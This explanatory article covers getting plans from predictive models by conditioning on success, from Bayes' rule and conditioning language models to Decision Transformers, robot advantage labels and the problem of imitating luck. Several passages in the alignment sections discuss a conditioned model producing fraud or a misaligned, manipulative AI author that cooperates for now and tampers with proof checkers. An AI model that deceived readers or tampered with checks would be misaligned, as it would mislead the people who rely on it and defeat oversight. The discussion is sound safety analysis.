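# Getting plans from predictive models by conditioning on good outcomes

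## What it means to ask a predictive model for a plan

Outcome conditioning is a way of getting a plan, a series of actions or a document from a model trained only to predict. The user tells the model that something worked, instead of asking it to find something that works, and has it predict what came before. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward, engineers have used this method to build game-playing programs that take a high score as input and predict the moves that go with it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, have proposed doing the same with language models. Their usual example is having the model predict a document that contains a full solution to the alignment problem.

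Suppose a small charity wants to raise a million pounds in a year. Its director could give a model one of three prompts: "write a plan", "choose the plan most likely to work", or "the plan worked; what was it?" The first is a request for a typical plan, the sort charities write. The second is a request to search for the plan with the highest chance of success, however unusual it is. The third is a request to guess how a charity like this one probably raised the money, given that it did. That guess favours plans that work, but it also depends on what people actually do, so a common, fairly good plan can be a more probable answer than a brilliant one that hardly anybody tries.

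### Bayes' rule for plans

A predictive model is a model trained to predict data (text, camera images, actions) that one can treat as having beliefs about the world behind the data. Its base distribution is what it predicts before it is given any specific information. *Conditioning Prompts and Fine Tuning* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, formalizes this for language models. The model assigns a probability π(x) to every sequence x of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Conditioning means fixing a constraint c and sampling from π(x | c(x)), the same distribution restricted to sequences that meet the constraint. A prompt is a very narrow constraint that fixes certain tokens, usually the opening ones, and the model fills in the rest.

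"The plan worked; what was it?" is also a request for a conditional distribution, and Bayes' rule gives its form:

P(plan | success) ∝ P(success | plan) × P(plan)

P(plan) is the base probability, how likely the plan was before anyone mentioned success. P(success | plan) is how likely success is if somebody tries it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, one divides each product by the sum of all the products to make the probabilities add up to one. Invented numbers for the charity show how the two factors can favor different plans.

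| Plan | Base probability | Chance of success | Product | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to past donors and hold a dinner | 60% | 5% | 0.030 | 38% |
| Find a sponsor who matches every gift | 39% | 10% | 0.039 | 50% |
| An unusual scheme that nearly always works | 1% | 90% | 0.009 | 12% |

The request "write a plan" most often yields the letters and the dinner, "choose the plan most likely to work" yields the unusual scheme, and "the plan worked; what was it?" most often yields the matching sponsor. Conditioning makes the unusual scheme more than eleven times as likely, but it still comes up only about one time in nine. A director who carried out whatever plan the conditioned model produced would succeed about 17% of the time, compared with 8% for a plan from the base distribution and 90% for the best plan on the list. Conditioning also can't produce a plan whose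 base probability is zero, however good that plan is.

The gain can be much smaller than this. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the example of a slot machine with two arms that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A player who pulls each arm half the time wins half the time. Given a win, the probability that the player pulled the better arm is only 0.505, because a win is almost no evidence about which arm was pulled. A player who then chooses between the arms with these conditional probabilities raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. This closes 1% of the gap to always pulling the better arm, even though enough data would reveal which arm that is. How much conditioning on success helps depends on how much the choice of action affects the result.

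Much of the difference between conditioning on success and choosing the best plan comes from P(plan) and from what counts as success, rather than from Bayes' rule. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews an older tradition that treats planning as inference. One adds a variable to the world model meaning "this step was optimal", sets its probability to the exponential of the reward, conditions on its being true at every step, and infers the actions. Levine assumes that all actions are equally probable beforehand. If the world is also deterministic, the most probable sequence of actions is the one with the highest total reward, so conditioning ranks the best plan first. Levine also notes that one can drop the assumption of equal probabilities and fold the base probabilities into the reward instead. On this view, a predictive model conditioned on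 success behaves like a planner that receives a bonus for doing what people usually do.

That bonus is large for language models because their base distribution comes from human writing. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) illustrates this with paperclips, borrowing from a well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into them. A predictive model asked for a world with a lot of paperclips describes somebody going to a shop and buying them. Among outcomes that meet the condition, the model favors the likely ones, and having even more paperclips does not count in an outcome's favor. Supporters of the method count this as a safety feature, but it also limits what the method can deliver when nobody has ever done what one wants.

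A prompt is not the only way to impose a condition. Developers can attach a label to each example in training, such as the final score of a game, and supply the label they want at the time of use. They can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a narrower objective. *Conditioning Prompts and Fine Tuning* gives "text that never involves violence" as a condition that no choice of fixed tokens expresses and that fine-tuning can approximate. The method there is to reward the model for the wanted text while charging it for moving away from its base distribution, a charge known as a KL penalty. If training reaches its optimum, the new distribution is

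π′(x) ∝ π(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for the text and β is the strength of the penalty. This is Bayes' rule again, with the exponential of the reward in the place of P(success | plan). The catch is that nobody has written the condition down. A reward for pleasant text shifts the model towards some class of worlds in which such text is common, and the developers may not know which class that is.

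### What a language model predicts

A language model assigns probabilities to text, so asking it for a successful plan depends on some connection between text and events in the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains this connection by comparing a language model to a model that has learned to predict what a set of cameras will show. To predict well, that model needs some representation of the world in front of the cameras, the world out of shot, and the cameras themselves. On the paper's account, a language model's "camera" is the whole process by which events lead people to write things, the writing reaches the internet, and a developer collects, filters and stores it as training data. The language model treats a user's prompt as something this camera recorded, infers which states of the world most likely produced the recording, and predicts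 from those states what the camera would record next.

We can get plans from a predictive model because it can infer earlier events from later ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, learning that we will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that it was already in the ground yesterday, even though finding it doesn't cause it to be buried. Similarly, we can condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for the observation one year later, and the model has to fill in the year between.

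The details a predictive model fills in depend on the information it has. Hubinger and his coauthors give the example of Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with data showing that he grew up in the Bay Area would rule that out and might infer an earthquake. So a model with more information can draw a stranger conclusion from the same prompt, and the prompt's writer may not foresee it.

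When a reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, objected that this picture was very strong, Hubinger and colleagues answered that they did not expect a model to contain an actual network of hidden states or to perform actual backward inference. They called both "conceptual handles". A commenter on an earlier post about conditioning objected that solving a problem does not require simulating it, and gave the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. The proposal can survive both objections because it only needs the model's probabilities to come out roughly as they would if it had reasoned backwards, whatever computation produces them. But the objections do affect how far to trust the picture for conditions unlike anything in the training data, and those conditions matter most for a problem nobody has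 solved.

### Observations and facts

A user can condition a predictive model only on observations of the world, not directly on its state. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera produces the same image as before. A user who wants to condition on "the diamond is in the vault" can therefore condition only on "the camera shows a diamond". Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, and every condition available through a prompt is of this kind. In text, a user who wants to condition on "the problem is solved" can condition only on something like "somebody has published an announcement that the problem is solved".

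Conditioning on a report of success instead of success itself can favour fraud. In the charity example, suppose that one charity in a hundred falsifies its accounts, that honest charities report their takings correctly, and that the base probability of the letters and the dinner falls to 59% to make room for fraud. Given that the charity raised a million pounds, fraud has probability zero. Given accounts that show a million pounds, fraud has a probability of about 11%, slightly above the 10% for the unusual scheme that nearly always works. Fraud is rare, but it produces such accounts every time. The rule is the same, but the likelihood is now P(report of success | plan), which favours plans that reliably produce reports of success, whether or not they succeed.

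Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, describes the same ambiguity in an author. A prompt introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher, and she then does well on a set of research tasks. The text so far is consistent with Alice being a capable researcher who means to help, an overconfident human who happened to score well, or a machine with other goals that is cooperating for now. Jermyn proposes making the overconfident human less likely by adding to the prompt that Alice solved 47 open problems, and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers confirmed her solutions. These are observations too, and a powerful enough Alice could have tampered with the checkers. Jermyn therefore suggests having her write out some of the proofs and checking them outside the model. This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but it does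 not work for advice that nobody can verify.

Hubinger and colleagues also ran a small trial with GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the title, after the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution and then outlined principles and strategies in general terms. The prefix moved the model towards documents whose authors claim more, but the output doesn't show whether those documents also have more substance, a reservation that Hubinger and colleagues share. The trial is more an illustration than a test, since it consists of two outputs from a model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on human ratings.

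More detailed conditions help up to a point. Developers could label every training document with its web address and date, so that a user could ask for a page at a newspaper's real address instead of any text with the newspaper's name in it. Such a page is harder to forge, but its address is still only part of the recorded data, and somebody could have mislabelled it.

### Where the idea came from

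Reinforcement learning usually trains a model to predict rewards, then turns those predictions into actions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead conditions on the outcome. The model receives the wanted reward as an input, in a command such as "get so much reward within so much time", and learns to predict the actions. Any stretch of past behaviour can serve as a training example, because it correctly shows how to earn the reward it earned in the time it took. Schmidhuber counts roughly half a million such examples in a single run of 1,000 steps. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to train agents that matched or beat established methods on some tasks.

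When using the model, one asks for a high reward. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes setting the reward input to its maximum. The best-known descendant is the Decision Transformer of 2021, a sequence model of the kind that underlies language models, which takes the requested score as an input. Russo groups it with a now common step in training language models, in which developers sample many answers, keep the ones that succeed and fine-tune on those. Both amount to learning to act "as you would have, given that you eventually succeeded".

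The alignment researchers came to the idea from language models. In 2022, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a writer under the name Janus developed the view that a language model is best understood as a simulator, which can produce many different characters without being any of them. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, published that July, credits Janus with the strategy of using a simulator to do alignment research. Jermyn's posts from the same summer tried particular conditions. The most ambitious describes a world that bans machine-learning research in the year 2000 and spends 2% of its income on alignment for two thousand years, until researchers "claim to have solved" the problem and write a textbook. The prompt ends where the textbook begins, so that the model will write it. Jermyn then joined Hubinger and three others in writing *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which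 brought the discussion together in early 2023.

### The main disputes

People who accept this account still disagree about whether the method is any good. Critics in reinforcement learning object that a success can owe more to luck than to the actions before it, so a model that imitates successes also imitates risky actions that happened to work. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) argues that such imitation can perform badly. Alignment researchers worry more about very improbable successes. If no human is likely to solve alignment by next year, then the most likely author of a text that claims to have done so may be a manipulator, such as a misaligned AI trying to influence the reader. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a major danger but still hold that careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of predictive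 models. Much then depends on whether further conditions can exclude the manipulator or only make the requested world stranger. People also disagree about whether sampling likely successes is a weaker form of search than optimising for success, what a model should predict when its prediction will change the outcome, and whether the heavily fine-tuned assistants that companies now sell are still predictive models.

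## Return-conditioned policies and the case for asking for a high score

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a return-conditioned policy is a model that predicts the next action from the current situation and a requested total reward. Supporters of this approach hold that asking such a model for a high score can replace optimisation. They have mostly argued this in the context of offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try out actions itself.

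Offline learning usually trains a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation or action, and then searches for actions with high estimated value. Each estimate is trained to match the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation, so an error in one estimate spreads to others. The search makes this worse because it tends to find actions whose value is overestimated, and the learner can't discover the mistake from a fixed record. Designers therefore add corrections, such as pessimism about unfamiliar actions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, conjecture that a sequence model can do without these corrections because it never optimises against a learned estimate.

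Training is also simpler because it is ordinary prediction, for which language model developers had already found stable methods that scale. Bad games are useful training data too, as Schmidhuber had argued for upside-down reinforcement learning. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) adds that one trained model can represent a range of players, and the user picks one by naming a score. Kumar and his coauthors hoped the model would also generalise to scores higher than any in the data, but acknowledged that it sometimes might not.

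### How the Decision Transformer works

The Decision Transformer treats a recorded game as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. For each time step t the sequence holds three items: the return-to-go R_t, the state s_t and the action a_t. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end of the game. If a three-step game earned 2 points, then nothing, then 5 points, its returns-to-go are 7, 5 and 5, and the sequence is

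7, s₁, a₁, 5, s₂, a₂, 5, s₃, a₃

Chen and colleagues feed the model the last K steps, or 3K items, with K between 5 and 50 depending on the task. At each state the model predicts the action that came next, using only the items up to that point. For a game with a fixed set of moves the training loss is

loss = −(1/K) Σ log p(a_t | R₁, s₁, a₁, …, R_t, s_t)

which is small when the model gives high probability to the actions that the recorded player took. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action. The loss covers only actions. Chen and colleagues found that also predicting the states or the returns did not improve performance, so the standard version contains no estimate of whether a requested score is achievable.

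The user sets the first return-to-go to the desired score and supplies the starting state. The program carries out the action the model predicts, subtracts the reward received from the return-to-go, and repeats the process until the game ends. In the Atari game Breakout, Chen and colleagues start with a return-to-go of 90, which falls to 80 after the agent has scored 10 points. The subtraction keeps the return-to-go consistent with the training data, where it always fell by the reward just received.

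Earlier methods of this kind usually used only the current state. With its context cut to the current timestep (K = 1), the Decision Transformer's score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier moves help the model identify which of the many players in the data produced the sequence. A language model similarly infers an author from the opening of a document.

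### The shortest path on a graph

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a search for the shortest route through a network of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step away from the goal and 0 for each step at the goal, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with no examples of skilled route-finding.

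The user does not know the length of the shortest route in advance, so cannot ask for it by number. In this experiment, unlike the others, the model therefore predicts the return as well as the action. Chen and colleagues multiply the model's probability for a route of k steps by (11 − k)¹⁰, which favours short routes. If the model gives a five-step route ten times the probability of a two-step one, the factors are 6¹⁰ and 9¹⁰, and the two-step route ends up with nearly six times the weight of the five-step one. A length to which the model gives zero probability stays at zero, so the method cannot choose a length for which no route exists. The model then predicts an action that fits the chosen length.

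The resulting routes were far shorter than the random walks and close to the best possible lengths, even though the method used no value function. But a good part of the optimisation comes from the tenth power, which strongly favours short routes. Conditioning only on "the agent reached the goal" would have favoured them much less.

### Results on Atari and simulated robots

The Atari test used four games and 500,000 recorded moves, 1% of what another program had produced while learning to play. Chen and colleagues trained three models per game and scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player. They mainly compared their method with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), then a leading value-based method with built-in pessimism. To isolate the effect of requesting a score, they also trained the same network without the return-to-go, which is behaviour cloning, or copying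 whatever the recorded player did.

| Game | Requested return, relative to the best in the data | Decision Transformer | Same network, no request | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | about 1× | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 138.9 ± 61.7 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | about 5× | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 17.3 ± 14.7 | 104.2 |
| Pong | about 1× | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 85.2 ± 20.0 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | about 5× | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 1.7 |

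Chen and colleagues describe their method as competitive with CQL on three of the four games, which is fair. The evidence that asking for a high score helps is weaker. Doing so roughly doubled the Breakout score, though results varied widely between runs, and it made no visible difference in Qbert.

Asking for more than the best return in the data also gave mixed results. In Seaquest, Chen and colleagues found that the score kept rising when they requested returns above the best recorded game, and they conclude that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But the gain over plain cloning was small, and the score was still only 2.5% of the way from random play to a professional's. In Qbert, requesting about five times the best recorded return did no better than making no request. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Chen and colleagues found that asking for half of expert performance worked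 better, because the data contained comparatively low returns.

HalfCheetah belongs to D4RL, a set of recorded data for simulated robots. On a scale where 100 is an expert, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over nine datasets of running, hopping and walking, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. Asking for a high score helped when the data contained both better and worse runs. On data that mixed mediocre and expert runs, the Decision Transformer scored 108.1 for the walker, against 36.6 for cloning. On data from a single mediocre policy, it scored about the same as cloning, with 42.6 against 43.1 for HalfCheetah and 74.0 against 77.3 for the walker.

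If that is all the request does, one could discard the worse runs and clone the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this too. On eight D4RL datasets, they report an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7 for cloning the best tenth of the data. They point out that choosing the right fraction requires trying several in the environment, which an offline learner cannot do. On the much smaller Atari data, cloning the best tenth did badly, scoring 28.5 in Breakout and 2.5 in Pong. There the Decision Transformer benefited from learning general skills from all the runs, including those with scores unlike the one requested.

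Return-conditioned policies beat value functions most clearly on tasks where the reward arrives late. In one, an agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty one and open a door in the third. Trained on 10,000 random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. Cloning only the successful runs reached 95.1%, so conditioning on success worked about as well here as discarding the failures. Chen and colleagues also changed the hopping task so that the whole reward came at the end. On the mixed expert data, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's stayed at 107.

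### Stitching and the limit set by the data

A return-conditioned policy copies the actions that went with a given score, so it has trouble when no single run in the data achieved the desired score, even if the data contain all the pieces of such a run. Suppose the goal in the network is G and the data contain two walks. The first goes from A to B to C to D and does not reach G within its ten steps. The second goes from F to C to G. The shortest route from A to G is A, B, C, G, which neither walk follows. Finding it requires joining the start of the first walk to the end of the second, which researchers call stitching.

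A value function stitches walks together by working backwards. The walk from F shows that C is one step from the goal, so B is two steps away and A is three. The return-conditioned policy is trained on A only through the walk that failed, where the return is labelled −10. No training example at A has a return of −3, so the model's output for that request depends on how the network happens to generalise.

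In Chen and colleagues' graph experiment, 15.8% of the generated routes did stitch together pieces of different walks. The set-up probably helped, because the model predicted a new return at every node, so on reaching C it could predict −1 whatever it had predicted at A. In the Atari and D4RL tests, the requested return is set once at the start and then only reduced by the rewards received.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list stitching as one of the approach's two main weaknesses, along with environments where chance decides much of the outcome. They note that users typically request the highest return in the dataset, which ties the method to the best single run it contains. Most of the fixes they discuss reintroduce a value function. One replaces the recorded returns with a value function's estimates, so that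 A in the example would carry −3 instead of −10, though the new returns may not match those that come up during use. Wang and colleagues instead train a critic, a model of the return to expect from each action, and penalise the policy when its actions' expected return differs from the requested one. Another fix, the Elastic Decision Transformer, varies how many past steps the model receives, so that a poor start need not determine what follows. These methods improve results, but they give up part of the original case for the approach, which was that it needs no value function.

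### Turning up the strength of the condition

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, start from a different limit. In Bayes' rule, they raise the chance of success given the action to a power w:

P_w(action) ∝ P(action) × P(success | action)^w

With w = 0 the policy copies the data, and with w = 1 it conditions on success in the ordinary way. Setting w = 3 conditions as if one had learned that the same plan worked three times out of three. For the charity in the previous section, raising w from 1 to 3 increases the unusual scheme's probability from 12% to 94%, and a director who followed the model's plans would succeed about 85% of the time instead of 17%.

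The method borrows a technique from image generators. A diffusion model produces an image, or here an action, by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Frans and colleagues train one network with a label for good or bad actions and hide the label in a tenth of the examples, so that the network learns to work with and without it. To generate an action, they compute each step both ways and amplify the difference by the factor w. Users can change w after training, whereas most rival methods fix the equivalent setting beforehand and must retrain for each value.

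They also prove that the resulting policy is never worse than the one that produced the data, provided that an action's weight never falls as its advantage rises. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same situation. Moving probability towards better actions cannot lower the average in any situation, and a standard theorem extends this from single situations to whole games. The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, which no trained network provides.

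One set of experiments used no value function. The model learned which actions people had taken before arriving at a given place, and it was then conditioned on the place to reach. With w = 3 it scored higher than the same kind of network with w = 1 on 17 of 24 simulated tasks and lower on three. The success rate rose from 4% to 30% in the largest maze for a simple moving point, and from 13% to 37% in one block-moving task with camera images. Many of the other gaps were smaller than the spread between runs, and success on four tasks stayed at or near zero with either setting.

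In a second set of tests, they used a value function to label actions as good or bad. The method matched or beat all the alternatives on 13 of 17 tasks, in some cases by a lot and in others by less than the noise. Frans and colleagues acknowledge that w should in theory have had no effect, because the label is either 1 or 0 and raising either to a power changes nothing, but it did have one. This suggests that some of the gain comes from the network extrapolating beyond the data and not from the mechanism in the proof. Performance also sometimes fell when w was too high, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. All the tests were in simulation.

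*Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) applies the same adjustable setting to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, so the idea does not depend on diffusion models.

### Advantage labels on real robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has applied outcome conditioning outside simulation, to real robots. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method for improving a robot model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The researchers ask the model for an action that is better than usual, rather than for a total score.

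The robot attempts a task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, sometimes taking over the controls to correct a mistake. A separate value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, then 80 after the robot takes ten more steps. The robot got twenty steps closer in ten steps, so the advantage of those actions is +10. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the training example is labeled "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. The robot model trains on all the data, and in use it always receives the positive label.

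The user then doesn't need to know which scores are achievable. A requested score can be unreachable, as in Qbert, but every task has some actions that are better than average, so "positive" always refers to something in the data. Labeling each short stretch of movement also lets a good stretch from a failed attempt count as good, which a single score for the whole attempt cannot do. This method needs a value function, which Chen and colleagues had hoped to avoid. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which applies RECAP to humanoid robots for shops, explains that the value function supplies labels during training and is not used when the robot acts.

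Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Compared with a version trained only on demonstrations for the task, the final model more than doubled successes per hour on varied laundry and espresso and roughly halved the failure rate. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. In a stricter folding test, where the earlier model often left the collar facing down, two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, raised the success rate to 97%.

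They also compared the label with other ways of using the same value function, on the task of folding T-shirts and shorts. PPO and a method that gives more weight to good examples both did much worse, even though all three trained on data collected with RECAP, which should have helped the other two. The weighted method succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. The comparison supports the label but isn't conclusive, because it covers only one task and the company implemented the competing methods itself.

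RECAP also loosens the limit set by the data, because each round adds attempts made by the improved model. Conditioning on better-than-usual actions improves the policy's usual performance, and the next round starts from that higher level. The box-assembly robot got slower after the first round and reached twice its original output after the second. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene, and that the robot finds new approaches mainly through random variation and human corrections. They mostly adjust the threshold for a positive label rather than use a high guidance weight, which they say can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements.

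Work on these labels continued through 2026. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* adapts the method to GR00T, a robot model with separate parts for perception and movement. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a model to predict the good-or-bad label directly instead of computing a score and applying a threshold.

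## Why conditioning on success can imitate luck

Chance has little effect in the games and simulated robots on which return-conditioned policies did well. Moves that earned a high score once will usually earn it again, so copying high-scoring players works well. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that most benchmarks for offline learning have this property, and that it hides a fault in the method. When chance affects the result, a high score can come from good play or good luck, and a policy that copies the high scorers' moves cannot reproduce their luck.

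In the charity example, P(plan | success) did not rank plans by how well they work, because it also favours common plans. Conditioning on a particular high score adds another problem, because a plan can sometimes reach a score far from its average.

### The gambling task

Paster and colleagues illustrate this with a one-move game with three actions. The safe action always scores 1 point. A mild gamble scores 1 point half the time and otherwise loses 6, for an average of −2.5. A wild gamble averages −5 and never scores exactly 1. The recorded player chose at random, so each action makes up a third of the data.

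Suppose the user requests a return of 1. Every recording of the safe action has this return, and so does half of the recordings of the mild gamble. Among the recordings with a return of 1, then, two thirds show the safe action and one third show the mild gamble. The return-conditioned policy learns these proportions and acts on them, so its average return is

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

A player who always took the safe action would average 1 point. More data does not raise the model to that average, because the model already chooses each action as often as players who earned 1 point did. Requesting more than 1 point would make things worse, since the safe action never gives more than 1 and the model would have only gamblers to imitate.

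In the recordings that earned 1 point, the mild gamble always wins, because conditioning on that score removed every player who lost 6. No policy could produce that set of recordings in the real game. A policy that imitates them, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck".

### Which goals a policy can reach reliably

Paster and colleagues turn this into a theorem. The probability of any recording is a product of two kinds of factor: how likely the player was to choose each action, and how likely the environment was to respond as it did. Conditioning on a goal can change both. The policy copies the changed action probabilities, but in use the environment responds at its usual rates. The policy therefore reaches the goal every time if, and only if, conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's probabilities as they were:

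P(next state | history, goal reached) = P(next state | history)

Here the history includes the latest action. In the gambling task, the mild gamble wins half the time in the full data but always wins in the recordings with a return of 1, so "earn 1 point" fails the test, while "take the safe action" passes.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect learning. Its standard is strict, and even a goal that good play reaches 99 times in 100 fails it. An earlier version of the proof was wrong because it used only the latest state and action. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires the whole history and a policy that remembers it. Paster and colleagues report that policies without memory still work well in practice.

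### Conditioning on an average

ESPER addresses this problem by replacing each recording's return with the average return of similar behaviour. First, a neural network sorts the recordings into clusters. It is trained to form clusters that help predict the player's actions but don't help predict what the environment does next. For example, it can group players who took the mild gamble, but it is penalised for separating the winners from the losers, because that would reveal the result. ESPER then assigns each recording the average return of its cluster, so winning and losing gamblers both get −2.5. Finally, it trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these averages. A requested return of 1 now matches only the safe action.

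Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the data comes from a nearly perfect player, and half from a player who drops every piece in that column. In 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the player earns 1 point for building a tile worth 128. The table gives each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1, with the standard deviation over three runs. CQL is the value-based method used for comparison in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

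| Task | CQL | Return conditioning (Decision Transformer) | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.0 ± 0.0 | −0.02 ± 0.24 | 1.0 ± 0.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.8 ± 0.07 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |
| 2048 | 0.7 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

The Connect Four score for return conditioning is doubtful. The table gives 0.8, but the text gives a ceiling of 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. If the lower figures are right, CQL beat return conditioning on all three tasks. ESPER scored highest on Connect Four either way. In 2048, using all 5 million moves instead of 5% of them made no difference to return conditioning's performance, as the theory predicts.

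ESPER and the Decision Transformer scored about the same on most of the D4RL robot datasets, which involve no chance. This supports the view that ESPER's gains elsewhere come from how it handles luck. The evidence is still thin, because Paster and colleagues built the three chance-driven tasks themselves and tuned ESPER separately for each. They also acknowledge that its clustering is sensitive to settings and can fail where the environment is hard to model.

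### When asking for a high score is enough

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that return conditioning finds a nearly optimal policy under three conditions. The requested return must occur in the data with some probability α from every starting point. The environment must be nearly deterministic, meaning that at each step it departs from its expected response with a probability of at most ε. And the request must fall by exactly the reward received, as the Decision Transformer's does. For a game of H steps that pays between 0 and 1 per step, the average return then falls short of the requested one by at most

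ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a ten-step game where 10% of the recordings have the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.12 points if the environment behaves unexpectedly once in 10,000 steps. If it does so once in 100 steps, the limit is 12 points, which is more than the whole game is worth, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples that come close to it. If the environment never behaves unexpectedly and the requested return is the best achievable, the policy is optimal.

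The user must also know what to request. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, and another gives 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise. A request for 1 selects the gamble every time, while a request for 0.9 selects the better action. In some cases, however, no request works. Suppose a good action wins 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, and the player in the recorded data chose the good action only 10% of the time. The two actions are then equally common among wins, because the good action's rarity cancels its advantage. Requesting a win therefore gives a success rate of 50%, although always choosing the good action would give 90%. The only other possible request is for a loss.

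The method can fail for lack of data even when each action has a fixed result. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game in which the first move leads to a rich route or a poor one. On the rich route the right action earns 1 point, but the recorded player took it only one time in ten. On the poor route it earns half a point, and the player took it half the time. As a result, a score of 5 is nearly 100 times as likely on the poor route. Only scores above half the number of steps are unique to the rich route, and in a game of 20 steps the recorded player scores that high less than once in ten billion tries. A value function can be used to find the better route from recordings of the separate steps.

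Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods mostly did better than return-conditioned ones on several D4RL datasets. The Decision Transformer did best on a set of 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, where the demonstrated behavior was already good and there was too little data for stable value estimates. They conclude that return conditioning is an excellent practical choice where its conditions hold, but not a general solution.

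### Choosing among behaviours by their average return

Yang and colleagues see two flaws in ESPER. It accounts for chance in how the environment changes but not in the rewards, and it can merge two quite different behaviours that happen to have the same average return. Their method, dichotomy of control, gives each recording a learned summary of what happens later in it. The summary may include information about the player's future actions, but it must not include anything about the next reward or state that one could not already infer from the history and the current action.

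To act, the program samples many possible summaries, estimates the average return for each, and follows the policy for the best one. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the policy's true average return if the restriction on the summary holds exactly and training introduces no errors. The method would therefore reject an action that gives 100 points with a probability of 1% in favour of one that always gives 10, whereas a policy conditioned on a return of 100 would choose the first.

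In tests on the two-action problem above with 1,000 recorded choices, dichotomy of control scored close to the best possible whether the good action made up 10% or 50% of the data. Return conditioning favored neither action in either case. On FrozenLake, a grid game in which the player sometimes slips sideways, all the methods performed about equally when the recorded play was good, but dichotomy of control outperformed the others as the recorded play got worse. It also did better than the Decision Transformer on most of the simulated robots to which Yang and colleagues added noise. It still cannot stitch recordings, and like most of the fixes for stitching, it brings back value estimates.

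### Whether conditioning can make things worse

The gambling policy loses money, but less than the recorded player, who lost about 2.2 points per game. More generally, Russo proves that when success is yes-or-no, a policy that samples exactly from P(action | success) succeeds at least as often as the behaviour in the data. As in the method of Frans and colleagues, the policy shifts probability towards the better actions. For a single choice, the relative gain in success rate equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. In the example with the rare good action, the gain is 178%, which raises the success rate from 18% to 50%.

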